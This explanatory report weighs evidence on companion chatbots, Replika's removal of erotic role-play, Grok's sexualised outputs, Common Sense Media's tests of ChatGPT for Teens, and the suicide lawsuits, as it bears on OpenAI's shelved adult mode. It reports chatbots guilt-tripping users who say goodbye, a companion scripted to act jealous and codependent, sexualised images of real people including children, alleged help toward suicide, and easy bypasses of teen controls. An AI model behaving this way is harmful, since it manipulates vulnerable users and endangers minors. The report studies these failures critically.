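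The result for time spent chatting looks more worrying, but it is the weakest evidence of cause because participants chose how long to chat. Long sessions may have made them dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have wanted longer sessions. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it more dependent, and the cause is similarly unclear.

Loneliness fell a little across the whole group, but so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or the season had caused either change.

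In the trial, people assigned to text disclosed more about themselves and, for the same amount of time, became slightly more dependent than people assigned to voice. Voice users did chat for longer, and the advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users. This may be the most useful finding for adult mode, because it gives little reason to think that leaving out voice would have limited attachment, if that was OpenAI's reason for doing so.

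None of the nine conditions varied sexual content, and nobody was assigned a chatbot that behaved like a lover.

### Experiments on companionship

Replika is an app that provides a customisable AI friend or partner. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships.

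Responses varied around the average. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. The measure included both helpful and harmful effects, so a larger effect was not necessarily worse.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano also checked which participants were still using the word games or Replika, whichever they had been assigned. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. This is some of the better evidence against the claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion chatbot, because the trial recruited paid volunteers from a general research panel.

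Other experiments found clear benefits. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after every daily session with a chatbot, and the chats helped more than they had expected. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. The researchers measured loneliness straight after each chat, so the results show short-term relief. That relief is valuable and gives people a reason to come back, but the experiment was too short to show the effects of doing so for a year.

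*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app, at several institutions. Its final comparison seems to include about 350 people. By week six, Flourish users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. That would put the average Flourish user ahead of about 63% of the control group. Both groups became less lonely over the semester, but Flourish users did so faster. Flourish is designed to improve well-being, so these benefits may not extend to romantic chatbots.

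For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers varied how a chatbot replied when people said goodbye. Some people got a plain farewell, and others got one of several manipulative replies copied from real companion apps, such as an appeal to guilt. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly more, and five of the six apps that the researchers audited used such tactics. These tactics don't depend on sexual content, so an adult mode that replied to goodbyes with a plain farewell might keep people chatting less than a nonsexual companion that pressured them to stay.

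These four experiments varied companionship, support or the wording of a goodbye. Neither they nor the OpenAI and MIT trial varied whether the chatbot would talk about sex.

### Longer studies and users' own accounts

The longest of these experiments lasted six weeks, and dependence may take longer to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and having less contact with people helped explain the link. OpenAI's advisers and staff feared a similar effect.

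The study doesn't prove that the companions made people feel worse. The participants chose to use Character.AI, and someone who is losing friends may both feel worse and chat more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. Encouragingly, 108 of the 439 participants, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether.

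The study measured companionship in general. *Frictionless Love* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely separated romantic companions from other kinds. According to the review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, research on AI romance relies on observation, whereas AI therapy has been tested in randomised trials.

Smaller studies look directly at romance. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) drew on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. The researchers concluded that the apps' features worked together to "manufacture intimacy". The study can show how that happens, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

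*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyzes posts by people who felt hooked on chatbots. Its three types are escapist role-play, companionship and endless questioning. Sexual content was not strongly tied to any one of them. Some users were hooked on sexual chats because they enjoyed feeling desired. Others liked getting exactly the content they wanted, including things they would be ashamed to ask a person for.

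A person who feels wanted by a chatbot may become emotionally dependent on it, while someone who keeps requesting custom-made scenes may develop a compulsive habit without caring about the chatbot. These are different problems, and a feature that limited romantic attachment might not help with the second.

Many users describe their experience as good. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about AI romance and found 200, about 6% of the total, that were openly affectionate. One person wrote of being "deeply in love" with an AI husband. Elsewhere in the discussions, people described emotional support, but also declining satisfaction and damage to their human relationships. Reddit posts over-represent people with strong feelings in either direction.

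Among the companion users in the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after an interaction, and 16% said they felt worse. About a quarter said they would miss personal conversations with AI a lot, and 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to other people. Although these answers are self-reported and most of the group had never used AI for romantic chat, they are hard to reconcile with the view that chatbot companionship is mostly harmful.

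### When Replika removed sexual role-play

The nearest thing to an experiment on erotica came in February 2023, when Replika stopped letting paying users have sexual role-play with their companions. On 3 February the Italian data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play everywhere, without warning its users.

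Replika companions that had flirted the day before now answered advances with "let's change the subject". One user told Reuters that his companion's change was "like losing a relationship" (*Limits on erotic roleplay sparks backlash among AI chat app users*). Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company restored the old version for anyone who had joined before February.

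De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023.

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts containing "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

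The share of posts that mentioned mental health rose fivefold, though from almost nothing. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds, so much of the anger came from customers who had lost something they had paid for. But searching for set terms misses people who describe their grief in ordinary words. When the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika and 40 to losing it completely.

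De Freitas and colleagues compared these weeks with the same period in 2022 and with a later Replika update, and found no similar rise in negative posts in either case. They accept that the posts can't prove the update caused the rise. Given the timing, it is hard to doubt that the update upset people, but it is much less clear which part of it did. Users lost erotic role-play, but they were also suddenly rejected by a companion that had been affectionate. Even users on the free version, who had never had erotic role-play, complained that their Replika's personality had changed.

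In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others that it had stayed the same. When rating how much they expected to mourn on a 100-point scale, users averaged 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. The average for the cold companion fell to 39 when there was an option to restore the old one.

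In an additional study in the paper's appendix, people imagined different changes to a companion, including the loss of erotic role-play. They felt that losing erotic role-play or becoming cold altered who the companion was more than losing its facial expressions did. This is the closest that any experiment described here comes to testing sexual content, but it tested only the imagined removal of erotica, not its introduction. It measured whether the companion still seemed the same, not whether anyone had become dependent.

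### What the reaction says about dependence

The grief on the forums shows that many Replika users were strongly attached to the chatbot. In the same research, 101 users recruited from those forums rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than one with a close friend, but not than one with a close family member. An earlier estimate found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot.

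Users can form this kind of attachment without erotica. People also mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it, and ChatGPT had no erotic mode. Erotica could still strengthen an attachment, but the Replika data can't show whether it created or strengthened one, because there was no comparable group of users who had never had the feature.

Losing something helpful can also look much like losing something addictive. Users in PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* described their simulated sexual relationships as mental-health lifelines. In Longreads, a Norwegian woman in her fifties said that her companion, Max, had helped her with lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. She had tried erotic role-play with him and "married" him in the app. Her distress at the change was a reason to have kept the feature if Max really helped her, but a reason for concern if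 she had come to need him in place of other help. Readers can't tell which from a forum post, and both may be true of the same person.

*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined app reviews in which users complained that Replika had made advances or sent "sexy images" that they did not want. Several had come to the app for emotional support, and some accused the company of using sex to sell subscriptions. OpenAI's condition that Naughty chats would use adult language only "when you ask" would address the complaint about unwanted sexual content well, if the model followed it.

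The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes a separate study in which a researcher named Rocha read several years of discussion on Replika's forum and found that users were particularly emotional about updates, most of all this one.

The case suggests that a trial launch of an erotic chatbot is harder to reverse than a trial launch of most software. OpenAI disappointed people who had been looking forward to adult mode when it shelved the feature before launch, but withdrawing it after a scandal might have taken away what some users regarded as a partner.

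### A study that would isolate erotica

*Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* argues that there is not yet a reliable account of how or why people have sexual chats with AI, or of the effects. It proposes starting with descriptive research, such as sorting forum threads by motive. It also notes that some people come for erotica and keep using the chatbots for companionship. Descriptive research would help researchers decide what to measure, but it would not show whether differences among users come from the erotica or from their reasons for seeking it out.

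Researchers could recruit adults who have verified their age and want an adult mode, then randomly assign each to one of four versions of the same chatbot.

| | Ordinary assistant | Romantic partner |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit sex | Ordinary ChatGPT | An affectionate partner that keeps things clean |
| Explicit sex on request | An assistant that will write erotica | A sexual partner |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of erotica, and comparing the two columns would show the effect of romance. The design could also show whether erotica does more harm, or more good, when it comes from a chatbot that acts as a lover. The model, its memory and its way of saying goodbye would have to be the same in all four conditions.

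The researchers would need to compare everyone offered erotica, including those who never used it, with everyone not offered it. If they looked only at the heaviest users, self-selection would again bias the results. They should measure dependence, using the scale from the OpenAI and MIT trial, and time spent with other people. They should also measure sexual satisfaction and the quality of existing relationships, so that the study can detect benefits as well as harm.

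A university would have trouble recruiting enough people for this study. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between people with erotica and people without it takes about 800 people in total. A difference of 0.1 takes more than 3,000. Rare, serious harm is even harder to detect. If erotica doubled the share of people who became severely dependent from 0.5% to 1%, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group. OpenAI could easily recruit that many and use a feature flag to assign them to groups.

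The study should run for at least several months, since four weeks may be too short for a strong attachment to form. A longer study would be harder to end, because participants with a chatbot as a sexual partner would lose it, as Replika's users did. The researchers could warn them at the start and withdraw the feature gradually, or let them keep it, in which case OpenAI would be running a small adult mode indefinitely.

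## What tests, incidents and lawsuits show about chatbots in use

Companies have sold sexual chatbots to adults and let teenagers use ordinary ones. The failures of these products suggest roughly how OpenAI's adult mode and its age gate might have performed, though no experiment has isolated the effect of erotica. The closest comparison is xAI's Grok, which is also a general-purpose chatbot with adult options.

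### Grok's companions and the undressing scandal

In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to the Grok app. The best known, Ani, is an anime-style young woman who flirts aloud. Chatting with her raised an affection score, and a high enough score unlocked more revealing clothes and more explicit talk. Instructions for Ani that became public in August told the model to play a jealous, codependent girlfriend.

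xAI's Ani combines sexual content with features that reward attachment, so it is a poor test of erotica alone. OpenAI's Model Spec has discouraged such features since October 2025, so an adult mode that followed it would not have included a character who acts like a jealous girlfriend.

Grok's image and video generator gained a "Spicy" setting in August 2025 that allowed partial nudity, and journalists soon got topless videos of celebrities from it. The app asked users for a year of birth but no proof, so minors could enter a false one. In January 2026 Common Sense Media reported that Grok was not safe for teenagers. It rates Grok "Unacceptable", the worst of five levels, on its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page.

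The biggest scandal involved pictures of real people. Around New Year 2026, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, began replying to photos of women and asking Grok to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the original photo. Some of the people in the photos were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of posts that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

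xAI responded in stages. On 9 January it limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, who could carry on as before. Five days later X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too, and would block such images wherever they were illegal. Reporters could still get similar pictures from the separate Grok app afterwards.

A better age check would have done little for the victims. Many of the people making the images were presumably adults, and the check would not have covered the people in the photos.

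### What a text-only mode leaves open

A text-only adult mode could not have produced these Grok pictures. A less discussed difference is that ChatGPT normally replies to one person in private, whereas Grok published its images where the victim's friends and colleagues could see them.

A user could still have asked for an explicit story about a classmate or a former partner and then posted it. The harm would usually be smaller than with a realistic picture, because readers would more easily recognise a story as invented. It would also be harder to prevent, because the system can at least detect that a photo shows a person, while a first name in a story could belong to anyone.

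Leaving out pictures and voice also would not have addressed users' attachment to chatbots, which is the problem Ani represents, or the problem of minors who got past the age check.

### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT has had no adult mode to test, but since August 2026 it has had a teen version, meant partly to keep sexual content away from teenagers. The fullest outside test of it is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The nonprofit's testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch on 18 August and half after. They used accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account.

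The testers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, which makes this a better test than most reviews of chatbots. But OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models on 6 August, partway through the first round, so some of the differences may come from the new models and not from the teen version. The testers also didn't test voice, image generation or group chats.

ChatGPT did well on sexual content, refusing every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in the set both before and after the launch. It also turned down a tester who confessed to a crush, but offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way".

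The refusals were less reliable when a tester only implied a relationship. ChatGPT refused when told "I want to kiss you", but it answered as a partner when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?" or whether it had seen any hot guys at the gym. Ambiguous remarks like these would also have made the "when you ask" condition in the Naughty chats description hard to apply.

ChatGPT did worse with violent role-play. In one scene it refused to play out a woman threatening herself with a gun, then narrated it in the next sentence. In another it said it would keep a carnival shooting non-graphic and continued, although OpenAI's rules for minors ban first-person violent role-play even when it is not graphic. An adult mode would have depended on finer distinctions, such as whether a scene was consensual or coerced.

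The teen version is also supposed to avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The testers ran 168 prompts about friendship, identity and similar subjects, and most of the answers were practically the same before and after the launch. When a tester mentioned having friends who thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

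### Crisis replies and parental alerts

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 prompts in the conversations about mental health should get a referral to some kind of help.

| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
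| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline 77% of the time, down from 88%. With 201 prompts, that fall probably isn't due to chance, but the separate fall from 77% to 74% could easily be. The reviewers judged much of the advice sound.

These results matter for adult mode because OpenAI's advisers worried about users who turn to a chatbot lover in a crisis. They don't measure how ChatGPT treats adults. But if it leaves out a hotline in almost a quarter of replies to a supposed 13-year-old who needs one, there is little reason to assume it would do better during a romantic role-play.

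The testers also tried to find out what triggers an alert to a parent. They set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert in these tests. The wider testing, which lasted weeks, produced four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and another came three days after.

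OpenAI said that alerts work only after two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and then added this requirement to its help page. That explains some of the missing alerts, but Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It therefore kept its conclusion that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

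Some of the other controls were easy to get around. A teenager could escape a parent's Quiet Hours by changing the phone's time zone, and could leave Study Mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a Business Insider reporter who posed as a 15-year-old and, after pushing back slightly, got an essay that ChatGPT had first refused to write. An OpenAI spokesperson said the feature was only just rolling out. That was a fair reply on launch day, but weeks later ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments that Common Sense Media gave it with Study Mode off.

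Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT an overall rating of "Unacceptable", the same as Grok's. The shared rating does not mean that the two are equally permissive about sex, because the group does not average its scores. A failure on one severe harm can decide the result, and here it was the failure to detect crises. The group takes money from industry as well as from philanthropy, and in January 2026 it announced that it was joining forces with OpenAI on youth safety, so it is not simply hostile to the company.

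### Accounts that claimed to be 19

The test most relevant to Naughty chats used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from these accounts, both during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually told ChatGPT that they were 13.

ChatGPT never moved any of these accounts into the teen version or asked for proof of age, even though its replies correctly gave the user's age as 13. The separate system that sorts accounts did not act on that information.

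The result seems inconsistent with the reported 12% miss rate for age prediction. If that rate applied to accounts like these, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing even three out of three would be about one in 600. More likely, the model misses far more than 12% of new accounts, or takes more than a week to classify them. A week-old account full of middle-school homework also seems like one that should get OpenAI's safer default.

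Innocent explanations are also possible, because the testers were not really 13 and something about their accounts may have looked adult. At least one account was paid, which is probably less common among children. Common Sense Media doesn't give the exact number of accounts, all of which came from the San Francisco Bay Area.

Still, a teenager who lied about their age at sign-up would do this, and if access had depended on age prediction, the user of each of these accounts could have turned on Naughty chats. OpenAI could have added a simple safeguard by having the model refuse adult content to anyone who says they are 13, even if their account is classified as an adult's.

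In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks. Fowler works with the institute that ran the tests, so the article is an advocate's summary of those tests and doesn't count as separate evidence.

### OpenAI's own scores for under-18s

In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate test results for users under 18 in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report (or "system card") for the model. Each score is the share of test conversations in which the model stayed within OpenAI's rules for teenagers, so a score of 0.984 means that it broke the rules in 1.6% of them.

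OpenAI builds these tests from some of the hardest conversations it has seen, including deliberate attempts to get round the rules, and warns that the results do not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. The share of teenagers' chats that go wrong should be much lower than 1.6%. The scores are more useful for comparing one model with another.

OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers the models that replaced GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT's chat window. GPT-6 Luna's reported score on sexual content for under-18s is 0.904. The score for emotional reliance comes from an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026).

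| Model | Sexual content, under 18 | Emotional reliance, under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.888 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.962 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.984 | 0.927 |
| GPT-6 Luna, October | 0.904 (reported) | 0.734 |

The drop from 0.984 to 0.904 means that failures rose from 1.6% to 9.6% of the test, a sixfold increase. On emotional reliance, failures rose from about 7% to about 27%. OpenAI cautions that it changes its tests over time, so scores from different cards may not be comparable. The comparison here is probably fair, because the Chinese article gives the older model the same 0.927 score that OpenAI published in August.

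OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company's strongest model, by contrast, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content. But free users get Luna, and most teenagers probably don't pay for ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media's results may also be out of date. Its testers finished on 28 September, and GPT-6 Luna began reaching free users on 8 October. The perfect record on sexual role-play therefore applies to the older models, and only a repeat of the test would show whether it still holds.

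Scores for the general rule on sexual content, which also covers adults, moved about as much in 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.836 at first, 0.989 after its May update and 0.970 after its June update. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 0.914. OpenAI tested the models alone and wrote that the product has an additional safeguard meant to stop "graphic erotic content" from reaching users. This is good evidence that OpenAI was still blocking explicit erotica in August 2026, including for adults.

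The swings in those scores also matter for an adult mode, because its filter would have had to separate permitted scenes from forbidden ones in the output of a model whose reliability changed every few months.

### Character.AI gives up on open-ended chat for minors

In December 2024, Character.AI tried to keep minors on its sexual or romantic chatbot service by giving under-18s a separate, safer model with more restrictions. OpenAI later took roughly the same approach with ChatGPT for Teens.

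On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. To identify minors, the company combined its own age model with checks by outside companies, including Persona.

The best-known case behind these changes involves Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, also sued, alleging that the app's characters had drawn her into sexual conversations.

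A 40-page assessment by Common Sense Media concluded that minors should not use companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika at all, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*.

Character.AI's decision suggests that the company no longer trusted a filtered version to protect minors, or no longer thought it could defend offering one. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators would have pushed it toward the same decision even if the filter had worked well. Whatever the reason, the new policy relies more heavily on the age check, since a 15-year-old is barred from open-ended chat if the system recognizes them as a minor but gets full access if it mistakes them for an adult.

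In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia, Peralta's parents and other families. They did not disclose the terms. In May 2025 a judge had allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, but the settlement meant no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Most of the cases against OpenAI do not involve sex or romance, including the one over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the signs, and offered to help with a suicide note.

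OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms by bypassing safeguards. OpenAI's account and the lawsuit's can both be largely true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still give a dangerous answer on another occasion, particularly in conversations that go on for months.

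Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued over her death. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

| Person who died | Chatbot | Sexual or romantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | Yes, central to the case |
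| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | Yes, alongside talk of suicide |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | No |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT | Not the main allegation |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT | Not the main allegation |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | ChatGPT | Not the main allegation |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | ChatGPT | Not the main allegation |
| Suzanne Adams, 83, and Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | ChatGPT | Declarations of love in Soelberg's chats, but the case is about delusions |

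As of October 2026, Fowler counted at least a dozen lawsuits that OpenAI still faced alleging that ChatGPT had fed delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. Fowler doesn't say what stage each suit has reached. Most of the claims are unproven, though the families often have long chat logs to support them.

ChatGPT had no adult mode in any of these cases, so they don't show how much danger erotica would add. The Character.AI cases make some added danger plausible, but they involve children and a product built around role-play, so they are weaker evidence about adults who ask a general assistant for an explicit story.

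The ChatGPT cases are stronger evidence against Altman's October promise to bring back GPT-4o's manner than against his promise to allow erotica. Raine and the people in the November suits had used GPT-4o, and if the families are right, its warmth and readiness to agree were part of the danger.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

One well-documented incident can show that a failure happens. After the tests on 19-year-olds' accounts, OpenAI can't credibly claim that age prediction reliably catches a 13-year-old within a week. But counting such incidents doesn't show how common the failure is without the total number of chats or users.

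If ChatGPT refused all 100 sexual prompts in a test, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to prompts like those tested, and a determined teenager may try others.

Lawsuits are an especially poor basis for estimating how often ChatGPT harms people. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion. At the world average of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 90,000 people in a group that size would kill themselves each year if ChatGPT had no effect. A dozen lawsuits can't show whether the chatbot raises or lowers that number. A case reaches court only if relatives find the chats, suspect a connection and get a lawyer, so lawsuits leave out many harmful conversations, as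 well as those that helped someone.

Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to a person in danger, which is the best reason to take individual cases seriously. To estimate how often such responses occur, outsiders need a sample of the chatbot's output. They could get one for Grok because it posted its images publicly, but ChatGPT's conversations are private. Only OpenAI could have counted how often an adult mode produced a forbidden scene, and even OpenAI would have had trouble counting the minors who gained access.
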